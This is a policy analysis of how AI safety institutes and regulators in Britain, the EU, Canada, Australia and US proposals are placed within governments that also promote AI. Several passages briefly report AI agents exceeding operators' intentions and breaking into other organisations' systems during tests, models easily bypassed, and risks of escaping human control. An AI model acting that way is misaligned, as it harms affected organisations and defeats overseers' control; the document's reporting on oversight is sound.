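The Asian institutes are all close to government bodies that promote AI. A cabinet-level science council set up Japan's institute, but its office is in an agency of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which regulated nuclear reactors before the Fukushima accident. The IndiaAI Mission, which also subsidises computing, runs India's institute as a network of universities and research bodies.

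South Korea has gone furthest in combining AI promotion and regulation by law. Its AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires the science ministry both to develop the industry and to enforce safety and transparency rules. The old Atomic Energy Commission had much the same dual mandate. The ministry promised companies at least a year without fines.

Araujo and colleagues suggested in 2024 that a second wave of institutes might give innovation as much weight as safety, which could appeal especially to developing countries. They also reported a criticism that the first wave's close relationships with AI companies, though productive, might affect its impartiality. Britain's institute is the best test of that criticism, because it has had the most money and has worked both in a ministry that promotes the industry and in the prime minister's department.

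### A taskforce with two masters

In April 2023 the British government announced a taskforce on the most advanced AI models, with about £100 million in funding. It was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and, according to the Institute for Government's *Artificial intelligence*, worked closely with a data unit in 10 Downing Street. Its chair, the investor Ian Hogarth, reported to both the technology secretary and the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. When the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November, it therefore sat in a department that promoted technology, but it also had access to the prime minister.

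Published figures for the UK institute's budget differ. Araujo and colleagues give £100 million until 2030, while the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) gives £400 million until the end of the decade. The larger figure fits better with the Associated Press report that the UK institute's annual budget is about eight times the American centre's. By October 2026, the UK institute had more than a hundred technical experts.

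The technology department had many responsibilities besides the institute. Its AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 called for far more computing capacity, and the department began setting up AI Growth Zones, where data centres get faster planning decisions and help with electricity connections. The department also wanted AI companies to invest in Britain, so a minister might be seeking investment from a developer while the institute was testing that developer's model.

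In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, in an announcement reposted by the trade association ADS as *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025). On the same day, the department announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. In the *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, the AI Now Institute, an American research group, noted the British institute's partnership with a defence laboratory and warned that frontier models in military systems create security risks of their own.

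The institute continued to work on loss of control after it was renamed. In an answer to the House of Lords that October, Baroness Lloyd still listed risks from autonomous systems alongside cyber, chemical, biological and criminal ones (*AI Security Institute*, 2025). But ministers increasingly described the institute's work in economic terms. When an MP asked whether the government's modelling of frontier risks was adequate, the minister Kanishka Narayan replied that the institute worked with security experts to ensure that AI "delivers on its potential for UK growth" (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

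### The promised law

The institute still has no statutory basis. The Labour government that took office in July 2024 planned a bill to make AI companies' voluntary safety commitments binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body. It repeated the promise of statutory status in its response to the action plan, a document mainly about growth. In April 2025 eWeek still expected the bill, but noted that Prime Minister Keir Starmer seemed to be moving towards a more business-friendly position.

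Ministers then stopped giving direct answers. When asked in July 2025 whether the institute would get statutory powers, Feryal Clark replied that most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use, by the regulator for each industry (*AI Security Institute*, 2025). A minister gave the Commons a similar answer in May 2026 (Westminster Brief). This is a reasonable way to regulate an AI tool that reads X-rays, since the medical regulator understands hospitals. It works less well for a model that can help someone attack a power station, because the danger exists before any industry has bought the model.

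*UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that by the autumn the government would not back a private member's bill to ban superintelligent AI but was considering narrower measures. In October, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that ministers would consider using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to get serious AI incidents and near misses reported. Such reporting would give the government more information but would not give the institute a statutory footing.

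### The move to the Cabinet Office

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and abolished the technology department in his first week. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), the Cabinet Office took over the AI Security Institute, AI strategy and the adoption of AI in the public sector. A new AI Taskforce beside the prime minister would lead the overall strategy for AI and "unlock the opportunities it holds for growth". The business department took on emerging technologies and support for new firms.

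The move gave the institute some distance from the officials who attract investment, but its new host department also has a promotional goal, which is to get civil servants across the country to use AI. If the institute found a serious fault in a model that a large public service had just adopted, the same department would have to publish the finding and explain the purchase.

The same people have also worked on both tasks. Until September 2026, Jade Leung was both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. When she stepped back from both posts to become the institute's vice-chair, Narayan credited her with building the institute and establishing the AI Growth Zones (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). Having one adviser for both tasks let the prime minister hear about dangerous capabilities from someone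 who understood them. It also meant that the adviser on data centres had a senior job in the body that tested the models running in them.

Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, cites Britain's Government Digital Service as a precedent for the benefits of being close to the centre of government. The service modernised public websites after 2011 partly because it had the Cabinet Office's backing and could push reluctant departments to comply. It moved to the technology department in 2024, and Burnham moved it again, to the culture ministry, at the same time as he brought the AI institute into the Cabinet Office. Ball also reports worries that AI policy had been spread so widely that it was unclear what the AI minister oversaw.

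The reorganisation was also slow. In September, ministers admitted that parts of the old department had still not been reassigned, as Koopman (2026) reported in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*. At the end of November, the institute's website still described it as part of a department that no longer existed.

### Seventeen days without new models

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute until US agencies had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) relays Politico's report that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, whose head had earlier told the American centre to stop publishing. A senior official said the reason was that the developers were American companies. Anthropic had already withheld its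 Mythos 5.1 model from the institute. After Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the company had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month.

The British institute could do nothing about the interruption to its access to AI models, because developers share them voluntarily. The Trump administration had reversed its position by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the interruption lasted 17 days, and conclude that the institute can no longer take its access for granted.

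Closeness to the prime minister may have helped end the dispute. The Cabinet Office said testing had resumed after work with developers and the US government, and a small unit in a technology department would have struggled to negotiate with the White House. But Burnham's meeting with President Trump in New York, two days before the request became public, had not prevented it.

A British law would have been only a partial remedy. Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so a rule covering models on sale in Britain would not have applied to it. If a company did want to sell a model in Britain, a legal power to demand early access would have given the company a reason to resist the White House's request or to launch later in Britain.

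### Regulator or independent tester

ControlAI, a British group that campaigns against superintelligence, wants the institute to become a regulator with the power to stop a model. The plan in ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* has three licences:

1. A developer would need a training licence for any model that takes more than 10²⁵ calculations to train, and would have to submit plans for reducing risks and shutting the model down.
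2. A data centre or cloud provider would need a compute licence above 10¹⁷ calculations per second, and would have to track its hardware and check who its customers were.
3. A company building on a licensed model would need an application licence, which it would get automatically unless it made the model significantly more capable.

The second threshold is much stricter. A data centre running at exactly 10¹⁷ calculations per second would take 10⁸ seconds, or a little over three years, to reach the total set by the first threshold. The regulator would therefore be monitoring many sites that could not train a frontier model in any practical time. This would require many inspectors, but it would make it harder to split a large training run among small centres.

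ControlAI proposed a regulator that it called independent but placed under the technology department, which was then promoting data centres. A security board would set the thresholds and could order a shutdown. The plan covers the regulator's powers in much more detail than its protection from the department. Without fixed terms or separate funding, a minister who disliked a refusal could replace the people who made it.

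The Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation founded by the former prime minister, wanted nearly the opposite. In a 2024 paper, it proposed an independent body, set up by law, with operational freedom and little political control, but no power to regulate. It argued that developers cooperate with the AI Safety Institute because they trust it as a technical body, and would stop if it could punish them. Its model was the National Data Guardian, which has statutory independence from the health department and issues guidance, while a separate regulator enforces the law. The Tony Blair Institute also warned that the government had promised independence to an earlier body, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, and never delivered it, which made the centre less effective.

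Events since 2024 have weakened the case against enforcement powers. The paper argued that the models of the time posed limited security risks and so did not justify strict rules. But in September 2026, Narayan told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* (2026) that the length of cyber tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the newest models were well ahead of that trend. The institute also lost access without having punished anyone, which suggests that goodwill was less secure than the paper assumed. The paper's argument for independence has held up better, though it accepted that Britain might eventually need a separate regulator for frontier AI.

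The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body that studies data and AI, argues that testing achieves little by itself and should be part of a wider regulatory system in which officials have a legal right to see models and can act on what they find. It also doubts that laboratory tests of a model can show whether the products built on it are safe.

If the institute became a regulator, it might acquire a duty to consider growth. Under the Deregulation Act 2015, regulators on a list drawn up by ministers must "have regard to the desirability of promoting economic growth". The list includes the Health and Safety Executive. The duty is weaker than a dual mandate, since a regulator can consider growth and still refuse an application. But companies can cite it against a strict decision, as they can cite the word "unnecessarily" in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's mission. Parliament could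 avoid this by exempting the institute in the law that created its powers, as it exempted the rail regulator's safety work from its general economic duties in 2005.

### Canada's commissioner inside the innovation ministry

Canada came closer than Britain to creating an AI regulator inside a ministry that promotes the industry. The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, part of a bill introduced in June 2022, would have let the innovation minister order audits of high-impact AI systems and halt any that posed a serious risk of imminent harm. The minister could also have named a senior ministry official as AI and Data Commissioner, who would have helped enforce the Act and used any powers the minister delegated.

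The deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio urged Parliament to pass the Act quickly. Critics, including Sam Andrey of the Dais, a policy institute in Toronto, objected that the commissioner would lack independence. The commissioner would have answered to the minister responsible for helping Canadian AI companies grow, and would have had only the powers that minister chose to delegate. The government had a more independent model available in the same bill, which left privacy law largely to the Privacy Commissioner, who is independent of ministers and reports to Parliament.

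The government replied that writing the commissioner's role into law would separate the role from the ministry's other work and let the commissioner build expertise. In late 2023 the government also offered amendments to clarify and strengthen the role. These would have made the commissioner more effective, but still an official of the minister. The bill died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025, before the question came to a vote.

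Canada had opened its AI Safety Institute two months earlier, in the same ministry. The institute does research and testing but cannot order a company to do anything. The critics avoided a regulator they thought too dependent, but Canada got no frontier AI regulator in its place. Anyone who opposes a badly placed regulator risks the government dropping the powers instead of improving the placement.

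### Australia's new institute

Australia's institute opened in 2026 as a unit of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, with no independent standing. A few months earlier, the government had dropped its proposed mandatory safeguards for high-risk AI in a national plan that relied on existing laws and regulators. The institute's role is to advise those regulators.

The weak position of Australia's AI institute was a choice, since the country already has a stronger body for online harms. The eSafety Commissioner holds an independent office created by law and can demand information from technology companies and seek fines. The AI institute's staff can only ask developers to show them unreleased models. Developers have less reason to agree than they do in Britain, because Australia is a smaller market and has far less money for testing.

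### Findings that a host might not want

Britain's institute has published unwelcome findings under both its hosts. In May 2024, while it was in the technology department, it reported that all five language models it tested were highly vulnerable to basic attempts to bypass their safeguards. It did not name the models, so the finding embarrassed the industry rather than any one company. It published its results on cyber tasks in May 2026, also before the move. That summer, it disclosed an incident in its own work in which an AI agent went beyond what its operators had intended.

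The institute gave its bluntest warning in November 2026, when its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Burnham that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, though they stressed their uncertainty. They added that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Such a warning would be unwelcome to any technology ministry trying to attract AI investment.

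*We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, records that the letter became public because Burnham asked the institute to publish it. The same day, he used it to argue for an international agreement during Britain's G20 presidency and announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. The recent Budget had also put £500 million towards testing frontier AI, cyber defence and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, though only part of that could go to the institute. This supports the view that closeness brings attention and money. It is weaker evidence of independence, because the warning helped the prime minister's campaign. A report that a government AI project was unsafe would be a harder test of the institute's independence.

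There is no clear public case of any of these institutes delaying a model's release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the British institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models came out, and developers may have fixed many of them quietly. Those fixes could prevent more harm than a well-publicised delay, but outsiders cannot tell which problems a company chose not to fix.

In an October 2026 speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan compared the institute's scientists to Britain's first factory inspectors. Parliament appointed four inspectors in 1833, after earlier factory laws had failed because nobody could enforce them. They had thousands of mills to cover and far less expertise than the institute, but they had a legal right to enter the mills. At the time of the speech, the minister could only appeal to AI companies not to release systems whose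 risks they could not control.

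## The European Union's AI Office and the national AI authorities

The European Union (EU) can require developers to give it access to their models, whereas Britain's institute has to ask. Since August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to inspect general-purpose AI models, fine their developers and take models off the market. It does this through its AI Office, which is part of the department that promotes European AI.

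### An office inside the digital department

The AI Office has no legal identity of its own. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, gives the Commission the power to supervise general-purpose models. Under *Article 88*, the Commission must entrust this work to the AI Office but keeps its "powers of organisation". The Commission could therefore move or split the office without a new law, much as American interior secretaries did with their offshore regulators.

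The AI Office sits within the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology (DG CONNECT). DG CONNECT's management plan guides the office's priorities and resources (Novelli, Hacker and colleagues, 2024, *A Robust Governance for the AI Act*).

If an evaluator in the AI Safety unit thinks a model is too dangerous to sell, the case goes from the head of the unit to the director of the AI Office, then to the director-general of DG CONNECT, and then to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty. Virkkunen is responsible for both promoting and regulating AI. Legally, the Commission makes any binding decision, and its members also include commissioners for trade and industry.

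Two of the office's six units, AI Safety and Regulation and Compliance, do most of the enforcement. The others work on research, innovation, health and AI for social benefit. The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists several promotional programmes, and DG CONNECT also supports computing infrastructure:

- The AI Continent action plan of April 2025 aims to strengthen Europe's AI industry. It includes up to five "gigafactories", very large computing centres for training AI models.
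- AI Factories give researchers and start-ups access to publicly funded supercomputers.
- The Apply AI Strategy of October 2025 encourages businesses, especially small ones, to use AI.
- GenAI4EU supports new uses of generative AI in 14 industries and the public sector.

The Commission decision that created the office in January 2024 made implementing the AI Act its primary mission. The office must also support the rapid development and use of trustworthy AI and help make Europe more competitive. This dual mandate favours regulation, but the office's publicity sometimes puts development first. For example, data.europa.eu's *The European AI Office* describes the office's mission as supporting "those building Europe's AI future".

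Virkkunen told the European Parliament in 2026 that the office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in the safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). In late July, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported 36 staff in the evaluation unit. Britain's institute has more than a hundred technical experts. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) advertised about 40 more enforcement posts for 2027, if the budget allows, on contracts of one year at first and six at most.

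### Powers over general-purpose models

The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them and respect copyright. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the Commission can add other models to this category.

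The Commission can request information, evaluate a model, require the developer to reduce a risk and, in serious cases, restrict or recall the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how the Commission evaluates models. The Commission can demand a model's source code and weights (the numbers that training produces), and as much access as the developer's own employees have. It can make the developer switch off logs that would show what the evaluators examined. It may appoint outside experts, but must consider any contracts they had with developers in the previous 12 months. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence that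 the developer broke the law, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings.

Before August 2026, the Commission relied on companies' voluntary cooperation. OpenAI offered it access to a new model while Anthropic was still under pressure to share Mythos, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. A Commission spokesman said the EU would get access to Mythos, if needed, once the Commission's powers took effect.

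The Act covers developers that place models on the EU market, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A developer that keeps a model for its own use, or offers it only to Americans, could therefore argue that the Commission cannot inspect it.

### The first four months of enforcement

The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies in America, Europe and Asia received them (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*), so the safety unit had little more than one employee for each company. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux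 développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

That summer AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Both companies told the Commission before the public found out, according to a report carried by Euronext. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (KIberblick, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesman as saying on 11 September that the EU could recall models in extreme cases. In October the office was investigating both companies over the break-ins, according to a Euronews report relayed in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

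Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents. One likely difficulty is that they happened during testing, so a company could argue that the model involved was not yet on sale in Europe.

In November the Commission asked both companies for more details, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter from three research and campaign groups, supported by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The letter urged the EU to move on to evaluations, market removal and fines, and to check what developers report about themselves. The Commission had not announced a compulsory evaluation, a recall or a fine by then.

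Four months is a short time, and EU competition cases often take years. But answering questions is a small burden for a developer, so these requests are weak evidence that safety prevails over growth in DG CONNECT. The conflict between safety and growth is also unusual here, because most frontier developers are American. Strict enforcement would reduce sales for few European companies and might help European products compete. A case against a leading European developer would be a harder test, as would one that led the US government to threaten tariffs.

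### "Complete independence" and Article 70

National authorities enforce many of the Act's other rules, such as those on AI that sorts job applications. Article 70 requires them to use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias" and to have adequate money and staff. It does not require them to be outside a ministry.

EU law is stricter about data protection authorities, which must act with "complete independence". The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, interpreted this phrase in *Commission v Germany* (2010). German states supervised the authorities that checked how companies handled personal data, and Germany argued that these authorities only had to be independent of the companies. The Court ruled that they also had to be free from direct or indirect state influence.

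The Court held that the risk of political influence was enough, without proof that a state government had interfered, because an authority might adjust its decisions in advance to please its supervisors. The judges also noted that a state government might favour companies that mattered to the local economy. Germany objected that removing state supervision would make the authorities undemocratic. The Court answered that parliaments could still appoint the authorities' heads, define their powers and require reports.

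In 2012 the Court applied the same standard to placement, ruling that Austria's data protection commission was not completely independent. The commission was legally free from instructions, but its office was part of the Federal Chancellery, its managing member was a supervised federal official, and the chancellor had a right to information about all its work.

| | Data protection authorities | National AI authorities | EU AI Office |
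|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | "Complete independence" | Independent, impartial and unbiased use of powers | No separate standard |
| Instructions | May not seek or accept them from anyone | No express ban | Works within the Commission's hierarchy |
| Resources | Own staff and a separate public budget | Adequate money and staff | Adequate resources, subject to the EU budget |
| Dismissal of the head | Only for serious misconduct or failure to meet the conditions of the job | Left to national law | Ordinary Commission staff rules |

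The AI Act does require the stronger standard for some state AI systems, such as those used by the police, border authorities and courts. Governments must have these systems supervised by a data protection authority or an equally independent body.

Complete independence does not guarantee strict enforcement. Ireland's data protection commission supervises many American technology companies because their European headquarters are in Ireland. In December 2020 it proposed fining WhatsApp between €30 million and €50 million, but the board of European data protection authorities made it reconsider, and the fine rose to €225 million in 2021. The AI Act created a similar board, but Novelli and colleagues note that it cannot overrule a national authority.

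### Three national choices

Germany's government chose the Federal Network Agency, which regulates energy, telecommunications, post and railways and falls within the economy ministry's remit. The agency has experience supervising large companies, but the ministry has a clear interest in industrial growth. The government's draft law would add an independent chamber inside the agency for the uses of AI that require the stronger standard, so the agency would have different degrees of independence for different tasks. In 2021 the Court of Justice ruled that German law gave the agency too little independence as an energy regulator.

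Spain created a new agency, the Spanish Agency for the Supervision of Artificial Intelligence, and attached it to the digital ministry, which also promotes AI. The agency's staff can focus on AI, but they depend on a ministry with much the same conflict of interest as DG CONNECT.

In late 2024 Luxembourg's government proposed making the country's data protection commission its main AI regulator. The commission already has complete independence in its work on personal data, so a minister would find it harder to influence its AI work. However, privacy experts may know less about other dangers, such as a faulty safety component in a machine.

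### The simplification law of 2026

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed simplifying the AI Act as part of a wider package on digital law, as described in CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*. The resulting law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026. It moved power to the AI Office and delayed duties on companies.

The office is now solely responsible for AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model, and for AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. It therefore supervises ChatGPT, which OpenAI built on its own models, while a national authority supervises a travel company's chatbot built on the same models. National authorities still supervise AI in some sensitive areas, including critical infrastructure, policing and regulated products.

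For the systems it supervises, the office can enter business premises, copy records, question staff and recover its costs from companies that break the rules. If a national authority suspects a violation involving one of these systems, it can ask the office to act, and the office has four months to say whether it will. The office must publish its decisions on violations and name the companies. The American testing centre has no such duty, although the EU rule does not cover the results of tests that lead to no decision.

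The law postponed the main duties for high-risk AI, such as systems that assess job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027. The duties for AI in products such as medical devices will now start in August 2028. One reason lawmakers gave for the delay was that national governments had been late in setting up their authorities. The law did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models.

The new law also requires the office to have adequate resources, which the original Act required only for national authorities. The law's introduction calls for enough permanent staff with technical expertise, which is hard to reconcile with the one-year contracts the Commission advertised the same month.

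### Inside the Commission or outside it

The main argument for keeping the office inside the Commission is consistency. A chatbot inside a large search engine falls under both the AI Act and the EU's law on online platforms, and the Commission already enforces the platform law. The 2026 regulation argues that one supervisor can apply both laws consistently. The EU treaties bar commissioners from taking instructions from national governments, so the Commission may resist pressure from a country that wants to protect its own developer. Central supervision also avoids the kind of dependence on one national authority that arose with Ireland.

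EU law is also an obstacle to a strong AI agency, though probably not a complete bar. Since *Meroni*, a 1958 case, the Court of Justice has limited how much discretion EU institutions can delegate to other bodies, but a 2014 ruling allowed agencies more power.

The European Parliament has long wanted the EU's AI regulator to be more separate from the Commission. It called for a European AI agency in 2017 and 2019, as Stix (2021) recounts in *Foundations for the Future*. Its 2023 amendments to the AI Act proposed an independent AI Office with its own legal personality, but the final law left the office inside the Commission.

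The Court's reasoning in 2010 supports the critics. If a state government might favour companies that matter to its economy, so might a commissioner responsible for Europe's technology industry. Officials inside the Commission who have other goals can also delay enforcement. In September 2025, while the EU was negotiating with Washington over tariffs, the Commission reportedly held back a competition fine on Google after its trade commissioner objected. It imposed the €2.95 billion fine a few days later.

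Novelli and colleagues compare a unit inside the Commission, a separate agency and a hybrid. They favour the hybrid, in which a Commission department keeps some of the AI work and one or more agencies operate at arm's length from it. They also want the AI Office's contributions to Commission decisions documented and disclosed. Otherwise, outsiders cannot tell whether the experts wanted something stricter than the Commission adopted.

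The hybrid may provide less distance than it seems to, because most EU agencies keep close ties to a "parent" department in the Commission. It could also divide a small group of evaluators between two organisations. The Commission could separate enforcement from promotion more easily by putting the two enforcement units under a commissioner who does not promote AI. This would not need a new law, but a later Commission could reverse it just as easily.

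## Proposals for a US frontier AI oversight body

The European Commission can already order a developer to withdraw a model, and several American proposals would give a federal body similar power. The proposals differ on where in government to put that body. In April 2024 Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King listed four options, and most later proposals use one of them. The main exception, a proposed private regulator funded by AI companies, gained powerful supporters in 2026.

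### The four hosts in the 2024 framework

The senators wanted developers to get a federal licence before releasing a frontier model. The licence would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, according to AGORA's archived copy of their text, *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024). Reviewers would check only for safeguards against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear dangers. They could license a low-risk model for open release and a riskier one for vetted customers only.

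The senators gave a reason for each host:

1. An interagency committee could combine specialists from several agencies. Their model was the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which the Treasury chairs and which reviews foreign investments in American companies for security risks.
2. The Commerce Department already had NIST and the Bureau of Industry and Security, its export-control office.
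3. The Energy Department had supercomputers, the national laboratories and long experience with classified information.
4. A new agency would suit risks that did not fit any existing agency's remit.

These reasons all concern expertise or legal fit. The framework does not discuss whether a host might also want the AI industry to grow, as Commerce and Energy both do. A committee would have the same problem, because some department has to chair it.

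### Proposals that chose Commerce

In December 2024 the four senators and Maggie Hassan introduced the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act. It would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, led by a Senate-confirmed under secretary. The under secretary would have been much closer to the Commerce Secretary than the director of the existing testing centre is, since the director reports through NIST.

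The bill was weaker than the framework. The office would have had 90 days to review a model's safeguards, with a "presumption of approval", so it would have needed a reason to refuse. According to the sponsors' summary, Senator Maggie Hassan's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, the office's mission would have been to prioritise national security while keeping the American AI industry "dominant over our foreign adversaries". That comes close to the dual mandate of the former Atomic Energy Commission. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

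Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) released a draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. It would write the testing centre into law and let the Commerce Secretary appoint its director. The director would license private auditors, and large developers would have to hire one to examine them twice a year. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the auditors could report violations to the Attorney General, and would have to do so if a catastrophe seemed imminent. The government could then sue for penalties.

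Under this draft, the Commerce Department would oversee auditors whom the developers choose and presumably pay. An auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient, and only the director's control over licences would counter that incentive. The audit rules would expire after three years, and for the same three years the draft would override state laws that specifically regulate how companies develop models.

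The sponsors' announcement, Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), argues for a single national framework but does not explain the choice of Commerce. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours. On 23 July Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026) describes as a stand-alone measure drawn from the draft. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the bill keeps the independent audits and incident reports and bases requirements on a developer's size.

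Obernolte also sponsored a bill that deals only with the centre. The House Science Committee approved it on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The committee's 16 June text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), would keep the centre inside NIST, with voluntary testing and no power to regulate. It would authorise $20 million a year, twice the current allocation but about a quarter of the British institute's budget. Congress would have to approve the spending separately. The centre's legal basis would expire after five years.

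The bill's size would matter less than the powers it gives the centre's director, who could send assessments directly to the National Security Council and would have a place in any White House discussions between agencies on AI policy. The director could also decide whether to publish a test result, which would have given the centre a legal basis to refuse when a White House official told it to stop publishing in June. But the bill does not require publication or protect a director who publishes against the Commerce Secretary's wishes.

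The bill also protects developers. The centre would need a company's consent to publish information the company had supplied, and no federal, state or local body could use that information to regulate the company's related activity. This might persuade companies to share more, but it could also leave officials unable to act on a danger they know about.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on 2 June 2026, proposes a stronger centre without the power to block a model's release. The centre's director would report directly to the Commerce Secretary or another senior cabinet member. Once the centre had enough staff and computing power, the most capable models would have to undergo its tests before release. The centre would recommend changes, but the developer would decide whether to launch and would have to publish the findings and its response.

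OpenAI says it favours moving slowly because the centre first needs technical expertise and credibility. It also wants to avoid a single gatekeeper. OpenAI begins its blueprint by arguing that no single company should decide the pace of AI development, but the blueprint leaves each company to decide when to release its own models.

The blueprint would also let a developer launch without penalty if the centre missed its deadline. This protects companies from a slow regulator, but it makes the centre's oversight depend on its budget. A government that wanted faster releases could leave testers' posts vacant and let deadlines pass, without having to overrule any of the centre's findings.

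### The Energy Department

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have proposed putting oversight in the Department of Energy. Their bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), would give the department 90 days to set up a testing programme for models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Anyone who deployed a model without doing so would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

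The bill is weaker than a licensing law because it requires developers to take part in the tests but not to pass them. A company could still release a model after receiving a report that the model was likely to escape human control. The bill does not specify whether the company must wait for the report before releasing the model.

The programme's main purpose is to inform Congress. Within 360 days the Energy Secretary would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Congress would have to approve any new definition of an advanced system, so a reluctant department could not narrow the programme's coverage alone, but the definition would also be slow to update.

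The bill gives no reason for choosing Energy, but the strengths listed in the 2024 framework apply, and the programme's classified tests would suit the national laboratories. The department's own plans for AI are a drawback. In July 2025 it selected four of its sites for AI data centres, and that November President Trump put it in charge of the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up scientific research with AI. The department could therefore be testing models from its own tenants or research partners.

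The Department of Energy also inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's promotional work. S. 2938 would again combine promotion and safety testing, this time for AI, but would not give the department power to approve or refuse a product. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day Hawley introduced it.

### An independent commission

ControlAI, the British campaign group that wants Britain's institute to license models, has a similar plan for the United States. The plan uses the same three licences and thresholds, but the American regulator would be a separate agency outside the Commerce Department. The president would nominate its commissioners for staggered terms and the Senate would confirm them, with neither party holding more than a bare majority. Fees from developers could pay for the agency, as drug companies' fees help pay for the Food and Drug Administration.

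An AI Security Board inside the agency would set the thresholds and could order a company to shut down a dangerous model. The agency would also ban AI systems with certain abilities, including the ability to improve other AI systems. This mandate is much broader than that of the senators' framework, which covers four dangers.

ControlAI accepts that moving the centre out of Commerce has drawbacks as well as benefits. It lists Commerce, Energy, Homeland Security or a committee like CFIUS as alternatives. It advises against the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, because legal limits on their dealings with Americans would make it hard for them to work with American companies. The June 2026 order nevertheless gave a leading role in testing to the National Security Agency, which is an intelligence agency within the Defense Department.

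ControlAI's plan is a campaign proposal, not a bill. It predates *Trump v. Slaughter*, so its staggered terms would now give commissioners little protection from removal. The agency would still have no host department with AI programmes to defend.

### How FINRA works

The fifth option copies the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates stockbrokers and is funded by fees. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) describes FINRA as a private non-profit that writes rules for its member firms and licenses the people who sell securities. FINRA can also investigate its members, judge cases, impose fines and exclude firms (Cato Institute, 2026). Exclusion is a serious threat because most brokerages can hardly do business without belonging to FINRA.

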